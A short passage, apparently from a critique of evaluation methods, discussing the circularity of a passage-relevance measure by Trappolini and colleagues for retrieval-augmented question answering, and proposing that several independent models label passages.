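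The measure from Trappolini and colleagues is less circular because it depends on whether the model answers, not on whether its answer is correct. But it still uses the same model to choose passages and to answer from them. For four of the five datasets, the relevance labels came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had seen the reference answers. The method also needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide. A tester without those probabilities could have several other models label each passage, then test a reader that took no part in the labelling.
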